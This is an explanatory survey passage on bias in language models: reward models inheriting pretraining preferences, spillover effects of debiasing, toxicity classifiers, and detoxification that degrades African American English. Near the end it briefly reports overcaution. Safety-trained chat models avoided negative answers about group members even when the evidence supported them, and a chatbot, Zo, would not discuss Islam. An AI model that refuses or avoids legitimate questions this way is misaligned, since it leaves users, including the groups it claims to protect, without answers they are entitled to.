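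Instruction tuning mostly preserved the order of the groups' expertise scores, but the income gap in reading level appeared only after tuning. A plausible reason is that instruction tuning teaches a model to adapt its answers to the user, so the model's internal associations can affect those answers in a new way. A prompted model's behaviour can therefore become less equal even if its internal associations stay much the same.

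### Reward models

Post-training itself often relies on a second model built on a pre-trained one. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. To build one, a developer usually starts with a language model, replaces the part that predicts words with a layer that outputs a score r, and trains it on pairs of answers that people have compared. The standard loss for each pair is

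L = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other one 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer pulls further ahead. The developer then trains a chat model to produce answers that score well, so a quirk in the reward model can spread to systems that share none of its weights.

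A reward model is in effect a fine-tuned classifier, so studying one is another way to test whether fine-tuning erases what a model learned earlier. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored a list of possible answers to 54 variations of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists had sorted the answer words into agency (individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family").

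Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The difference was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. To compare the two families across the whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues used a score that is large when two models disagree about a word that at least one of them is likely to say:

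score(w) = ½ [p_Gemma(w) + p_Llama(w)] × [log p_Llama(w) − log p_Gemma(w)]

If Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.5 and Gemma gives it 0.1, the score is 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.48. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

### How much preference data it takes

The ten public reward models differ in more than their starting point, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training but never closed, and it did not narrow further. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap shrank as the data increased, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it.

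That amount wasn't always enough. A third reward model, built on Qwen2.5, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and still differed from both others after more than 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models had a clear gap even after training on over 630,000 comparisons, but their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its preferences too.

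All of the team's own runs used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed. Debiasing tends to last longer when those weights are fixed, and unwanted preferences may too. Full fine-tuning might have closed the gap with less data.

These results fit the idea that fine-tuning mainly changes the parts of a model that help predict the labels. Comparisons between chatbot answers probably contain little information about whether "freedom" is better than "love", so training on them would do little to change a model's bias toward one or the other.

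The finding's relevance to social bias is less clear. Christian and colleagues didn't test how reward models score answers about different groups, and scoring "love" above "freedom" isn't a prejudice against anyone. There is an indirect link, because agency and communion correspond roughly to competence and warmth, two dimensions on which people stereotype each other. Earlier research on recommendation letters found that writers described women as more communal and less agentic than men. A reward model that gives communal language higher scores could therefore rate a typical letter about a woman differently from one about a man, even if it didn't respond to gender itself. A test for social bias would need to compare how reward models built on different language models score answers that are identical except for the group mentioned.

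## Can debiasing create new biases or worsen others?

Developers who reduce a model's gender bias often test only for gender bias afterwards, so they could miss a change for the worse in how the model treats religion. Warnings about side effects like this tend to combine three separate claims:

- Contextual models hold biases that static vectors do not.
- Reducing bias against one group increases bias against another, which researchers call spillover.
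- Debiasing reverses a stereotype, or makes a model worse at handling the language a group uses.

### New biases or new tests?

The evidence that contextual models hold extra biases comes largely from new measurement methods. May and colleagues' SEAT and Kurita and colleagues' log probability score can both reveal an association in BERT, but they don't show that static vectors lack it. Showing that would require a test that works on both BERT and static vectors.

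The claim looks most plausible for intersectional bias, which is bias against people who belong to two groups at once, such as Black women, beyond what a model shows towards women or Black people in general. In *Unequal Representations*, Lepori (2020) compared patterns of similarity between sets of words and found this bias in both GloVe's static vectors and BERT. Guo and Caliskan (2021) also found that they could use static vectors alone to identify traits associated with, for example, African American women but not with women or African Americans in general.

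Contextual models can, however, have a bias that appears only in some sentences. Suppose "nurse" leans towards women by 0.4 in sentences about hospitals and towards men by 0.4 in sentences about the army. A static vector, which blends all the uses of a word, could look neutral. Guo and Caliskan designed CEAT for this situation. It samples many contexts and reports how much the bias varies between them. Seshadri and colleagues found a real example, in which changing "is" to "was" tripled a score. But all of these studies measured what models had learned from ordinary text. They give developers more to check after debiasing, but they don't show that debiasing creates new biases.

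### 160 attempts to remove one bias

Chand and colleagues directly tested whether targeting one bias changes others. They took ten generative models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from seven families including Llama, Gemma and Mistral, and applied four methods to each: BiasEdit, a debiasing prompt, subtracting a bias direction in one layer, and subtracting it in five layers. Each method targeted gender, profession, race and religion in turn, for a total of 160 experiments. After each experiment, they ran StereoSet for all four categories, which gave 160 results for the targeted bias and 480 for the others.

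Chand and colleagues found that debiasing significantly improved the ICAT score for the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases (33 of 160), but significantly worsened scores for untargeted biases in 31.5% (151 of 480). They conclude that there is "no free lunch" in debiasing, and attribute the damage to entangled concepts. Training text often discusses religion together with ethnicity, jobs and gender roles, so changing how the model represents gender may also disturb how it represents religion.

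ICAT also falls when a model gets worse at language modelling, so these figures don't measure prejudice alone. If an edit aimed at gender lowers a model's language modelling score from 90 to 80 and leaves its stereotype score for religion at 60, its ICAT score for religion still falls from 72 to 64.

Debiasing often seems to have created or worsened biases. When the methods targeted profession, the ICAT score for profession itself fell by an average of 3.16 points. When they targeted race, the score for race fell by 1.70 and the score for profession by 3.20. If debiasing moved prejudice from one group to another, we would expect the targeted score to rise and the others to fall. A drop in both looks more like general damage, and seven of the ten models became less coherent on average. The smaller models generally lost the most coherence.

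By the stereotype score alone, the methods still did poorly. BiasEdit lowered the targeted score in 72.5% of its runs, the prompt in 45%, subtraction in five layers in 42.5% and subtraction in one layer in 35%. The total is 78 of 160 runs, roughly what chance would give. Even BiasEdit's result may be inflated, since its training examples came from the same StereoSet items that the other methods used. Much of the experiment therefore tests what happens when debiasing fails, which is less interesting than what happens when it works. Still, Chand and colleagues' plot of all the runs has a dense cluster in which the targeted stereotype weakened while the others grew stronger.

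Religion showed the largest improvements and deteriorations when the methods targeted other biases. Chand and colleagues suggest that religion is especially entangled with other topics, but they also point out that the benchmark has few religious items. It has 78, compared with 242 for gender, 827 for profession and 976 for race. With a language modelling score of 90, switching one religious item from the stereotype to its opposite changes ICAT by about 2.3 points, while switching one race item changes it by about 0.2. Noise is the likelier explanation, because gender, with the next fewest items, also had the next largest swings.

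### Training on gender alone

A different benchmark and training method gave more mixed results. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,847 questions about women and men from the BBQ benchmark, then tested them on its other categories. Each question has two versions. In one example, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a bad teacher. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the right answer is "Not answerable". The clear version adds that the woman has many bad reviews.

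They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(β [log (p_new(better) / p_old(better)) − log (p_new(worse) / p_old(worse))])

Suppose training doubles the probability of "Not answerable" and halves that of "The female teacher". The study uses β = 0.1, so the expression inside σ is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

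With both versions of the questions taken together, accuracy rose significantly in all three models for every category, including race, religion and age, which is the opposite of spillover. But on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell significantly in all three models. In Llama it also fell for sexual orientation and disability.

That is evidence that an average can hide harm to a particular group, but it isn't clear that the harm was more stereotyping. On an ambiguous question, a model is wrong if it names anybody, whether or not its answer fits the stereotype. The training also rewarded models for naming the right person when the evidence was clear, so they may have started naming people when it wasn't. Some of Mistral's overall gain probably came from learning to answer in the required format, which it had often failed to do before. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge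 that training and testing on the same benchmark makes it hard to separate what a model learned about fairness from what it learned about the questions.

### When other biases fall too

In other experiments, debiasing for one or two groups mostly helped the rest. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, describe a method called HEIMAT, which uses the model's own associations to produce its training material. It gives the model simple prompts to find out which groups it links to a situation, then builds sets of prompts that differ only in the group. Training makes the model's predictions more alike across each set by minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

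L = (1/n) × sum over prompts i of D(pᵢ ‖ m)

Here pᵢ is the model's distribution over the next word after prompt i, m is the average of those distributions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the model predicts "nurse" with probability 0.8 and "doctor" with probability 0.2 after "woman", and the reverse after "man", the average is 0.5 for each word and the loss is 0.19. The loss is zero when the two predictions are the same.

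Lan and colleagues debiased three English and two French encoder models for gender and race only. They then measured the other seven categories in CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is ideal. These are the results for three of them:

| CrowS-Pairs score, before → after | Religion | Nationality | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.4 → 43.8 | 62.9 → 64.2 | 61.7 → 58.3 |
| ALBERT | 59.1 → 50.5 | 51.6 → 47.2 | 86.7 → 75.0 |
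| TinyBERT | 31.4 → 33.3 | 54.7 → 46.5 | 56.7 → 48.3 |
| CamemBERT (French) | 65.2 → 62.6 | 62.5 → 37.9 | 62.1 → 77.3 |
| FrALBERT (French) | 72.2 → 65.2 | 60.5 → 60.9 | 42.4 → 48.5 |

Of the 35 untargeted scores, 26 moved closer to 50 and nine moved away, so Lan and colleagues overstate the improvement when they describe it as consistent. CamemBERT's score for disability, for instance, got much worse. Scores for religion improved in all five models, though in TinyBERT the change amounts to two sentence pairs.

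They infer that different biases are probably correlated inside the models, so that reducing one reduces others. But the training may instead have weakened the models' preferences between sentences of any kind, since the targeted scores moved closer to 50 in seven of ten cases, about the same rate as the untargeted ones. A model that has become worse at modelling language also tends to score closer to 50, and CrowS-Pairs has no check for this. The debiased models did keep their scores on standard language tasks, but the encoder models were fine-tuned for those tasks before being tested, which could have repaired any damage.

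Teaching a model a general procedure might carry over better than changing particular associations. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) turned five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people into three-step procedures for a language model. One procedure is to recognise the stereotype in a statement, imagine a person who contradicts it, and describe that person in detail. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples of these procedures that covered only gender, and bias in categories it hadn't trained on fell by up to 14.8%. One passage in the paper gives this figure in percentage points, which would be a larger effect. All five techniques carried over to some extent. They caution that they can't tell whether the model processes social information differently or has only become better at giving answers that score well.

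### Correlated biases in a toxicity classifier

Both results concern general models, but Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022), in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, found something similar in toxicity classifiers. They trained a small network on vectors from multilingual DistilBERT, using about 404,000 online comments, and added a constraint that kept each group's error rates close to the overall rates. Their bias score is the sum of FPED and FNED, so lower is better.

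| Classifier debiased for | Gender bias | Racial bias | Religious bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.4 | 66.0 | 41.2 | 85.1% |
| Gender | 5.5 | 47.8 | 26.5 | 89.8% |
| Race | 7.8 | 39.6 | 35.0 | 89.5% |
| Religion | 11.3 | 66.5 | 26.4 | 89.4% |

Debiasing for gender reduced religious bias almost as much as debiasing for religion did, but debiasing for religion slightly increased gender and racial bias. Cheng and colleagues compare the pattern with findings in psychology that people who are prejudiced against one group tend to be prejudiced against others.

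A simpler explanation for part of this is that debiasing seems to have mainly made the classifier flag fewer comments. Fewer false alarms would shrink the gaps for every group at once. Debiasing raised accuracy by more than four points without improving the AUC, and flagging fewer comments can raise accuracy by itself when most comments aren't toxic. Only 11.4% of these were, so a program that flagged nothing would be right 88.6% of the time, more often than the original classifier. This can't be the full explanation, because the classifier debiased for religion was about as accurate as the others but had no less racial bias.

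A classifier can treat women and men equally, and Black and white people equally, but still be unfair to people who belong to a particular combination of these groups, such as Black women. For example, it might be given 100 harmless comments about each of four groups and flag 30 about Black women, 10 about Black men, 10 about white women and 30 about white men. The false positive rate is then 20% for women, men, Black people and white people, yet the classifier flags harmless comments about Black women three times as often as those about Black men.

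When Cheng and colleagues constrained gender, race and religion together, the resulting classifier was more likely to wrongly flag a comment as toxic if it mentioned two identities, such as Black men, than if it mentioned only one. Comments that mentioned two were also more often toxic in the labelled data, but the classifier exaggerated the difference.

### One direction after another

With static word vectors, removing one bias can interfere with removing another. Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0, 0), the race direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a word's vector is (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the gender component leaves (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the race component from that gives (−0.48, 0.36, 1). The word no longer has a race component, but it has regained a gender component about half as large as the original and in the opposite direction. This happens whenever the two directions aren't at right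 angles. Removing the word's entire component in the plane containing both directions avoids the problem and leaves (0, 0, 1).

Cheng and colleagues tested hard debiasing in sequence on word2vec vectors trained on Reddit posts. They measured the average cosine distance between words for a group and words that shouldn't be associated with it, such as "Muslim" and "terrorist", so a larger distance is better.

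| Distance for | Original vectors | Debiased directly | Debiased after another category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.695 | 0.654 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.889–0.892 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.937 | 0.865 |

Debiasing for one category barely changed the scores for the others. But it made the next round of debiasing much less effective, and for race the benefit disappeared. Vectors debiased for religion and then gender still completed "man is to chairman as woman is to" with "secretary".

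Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the bias subspaces. Overlap alone doesn't predict it, because the most recent subtraction always removes its own direction completely, and only the earlier one is partly reversed. The results were also nearly identical whichever category was debiased first, although the angles between the subspaces differ. The cause may be part of the procedure, such as repeating the rescaling and equalising steps.

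### Stereotypes that reverse

Several methods have overshot and replaced a stereotype with its opposite. ADELE did this in BERT, and so did Arzaghi and colleagues' unlearning in Gemma-2 before they added a penalty. HEIMAT also did it to groups it didn't target, where nine of 35 scores fell from above 50, the balanced score, to below it. Some ended close to 50, but CamemBERT's nationality score went from 62.5 to 37.9, almost as far from balance as before. In Sun and colleagues' study of hate speech detection, debiasing word2vec vectors also seemed to reverse which gender's abuse the classifier missed more often.

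Common ways of reporting results hide such reversals. Raj and colleagues, like many others, measure the distance from 50, so a fall from 62 to 38 looks like no change. Chand and colleagues count any reduction in the stereotype score as a success, so the same fall would count as one. Developers need to see which side of 50 a score is on as well as how far it is from 50.

For large chat models, the current evidence of overcorrection mostly concerns excessive caution. Paraschou and colleagues found that the three models they tested usually did worse on clear questions than on ambiguous ones before gender training. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the models reluctant to give a negative answer about a member of a social group even when the text plainly supported it. They also cite a 2025 comparison of versions of Llama 3 70B, which found that the safety-trained version often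 failed to represent race in its early layers when the context was ambiguous. The 2025 researchers argue that a model that doesn't represent race is less likely to apply the safeguards it has learned, so training meant to reduce bias can increase it in less obvious cases.

Neither finding shows a model favouring the groups that a stereotype disadvantages. Such favouring would matter most in hiring, but Fuentes and Mueller's hiring test with altered names found no significant preference in either direction, though it could have missed a moderate one.

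### A model that loses a dialect

Attempts to stop models from producing abuse can make them worse at handling some groups' language. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four such methods to GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. The first trained GPT-2 further on harmless comments. The second used a toxicity classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal vectors as it generated text. The third, GeDi, combined GPT-2's word probabilities with those of a smaller model. The fourth generated ten texts and kept the least toxic.

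"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English, on versions of the same tweets in the English more common among white Americans, and on 1,000 harmless tweets containing identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". With the method that adjusts the model's internal vectors, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the tweets in the English more common among white Americans and 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms. All the methods that alter the model's word predictions disproportionately affected African American English and identity terms.

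Stronger settings widened the gap in perplexity between African American English and white-aligned English. Ordinary GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English. With GeDi at its strongest setting in the experiment, it was nearly 400 times as high, but the model was badly damaged at that setting. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a hundredth of that strength for their main comparison.

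Crowd workers compared continuations of 100 tweets by ordinary and detoxified GPT-2. They rated the detoxified versions less toxic, but also tended to find them less fluent and less on topic, especially when the tweet was in African American English. Workers preferred text from GeDi, one of the detoxification methods, for staying on topic only half as often with those tweets as with white-aligned ones.

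Xu and colleagues blame the comments used for detoxification, which annotators had disproportionately labelled toxic when they contained African American English or mentioned minorities. A model that learns to avoid toxicity from those labels also learns to avoid discussing Muslims. The paper mentions Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Avoiding the subject excludes Muslims from ordinary conversation, even though a user may see it as a safe choice by the developer. Speakers of African American English may also have to change how they write to get a useful answer.

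This is good evidence about detoxification but weaker evidence about debiasing, because none of the four methods was designed to reduce stereotypes. Swapping identity terms in training text gives the model more harmless sentences about Muslims, which should have the opposite effect. The risk is greatest when a filter or classifier trained on biased labels determines what the debiased model may learn or say.

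### Bias that moves to another word

When a word in the labelled comments is replaced, its replacement can also take on the association with toxicity. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, call this bias shift. They examined a method that replaces words a classifier over-reacts to with more general ones from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. "Muslim", "woman" and "man" all become "being", "feminist" becomes "someone", and "hate" becomes "state". Earlier researchers had checked only whether the original words still triggered the classifier.

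Garg and colleagues checked the replacements too. They trained a classifier based on BERTweet, a relative of BERT trained on tweets, and gave it each word as a complete text. The bias measure is

pB = mean over words t of |p(toxic | t) − φ|

where φ is a reference value, for example one that ignores any score up to 0.5. For the original words, pB fell from 0.027 to 0. For the replacements, it rose from 0.002 to 0.016.

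The replacements took on much of the bias, although less than the original words had lost. Words like "someone" are also very common in harmless comments, so even a small bias against them could cause many false alarms. Garg and colleagues suggest following up by adding harmless comments that contain the general words. Such comments are easier to collect than harmless ones about Muslims.

In a summary of the survey, Masud and Chakraborty (2022) conclude that biases can easily change from one form to another. This is a broad conclusion to draw from a proof of concept with three replacement words on one dataset. The proof of concept also changed the labelled comments, so a debiased general model might not behave the same way. Something similar may happen with prompting, however, since Wang and Song's definition of hate speech possibly left immigrants less protected.

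### Are contextual models more prone to side effects?

Side effects of debiasing were common before contextual models. Fersini and colleagues warned in 2023 that removing a gender direction from static vectors can introduce unintended biases. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which debiased static vectors made a text classifier more biased. Spillover between attributes also occurs outside language models. Paraschou and colleagues cite a 2024 study of machine learning methods that improve fairness for one attribute, such as sex. On average, these methods reduced fairness for another attribute in 57.5% of the scenarios tested.

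None of the spillover studies applies the same method to static and contextual models and compares the damage, so it remains unproven that contextual models are especially prone to spillover. The claim is plausible because a contextual model uses the same weights to process "nurse" and "Muslim", so an edit aimed at one can affect the other. Those shared weights could equally explain why debiasing for gender sometimes reduces religious bias. The choice of method seems to matter at least as much as the type of model. The four methods in Chand and colleagues' study had very different success rates on the same ten models, and BiasEdit's results varied the most.
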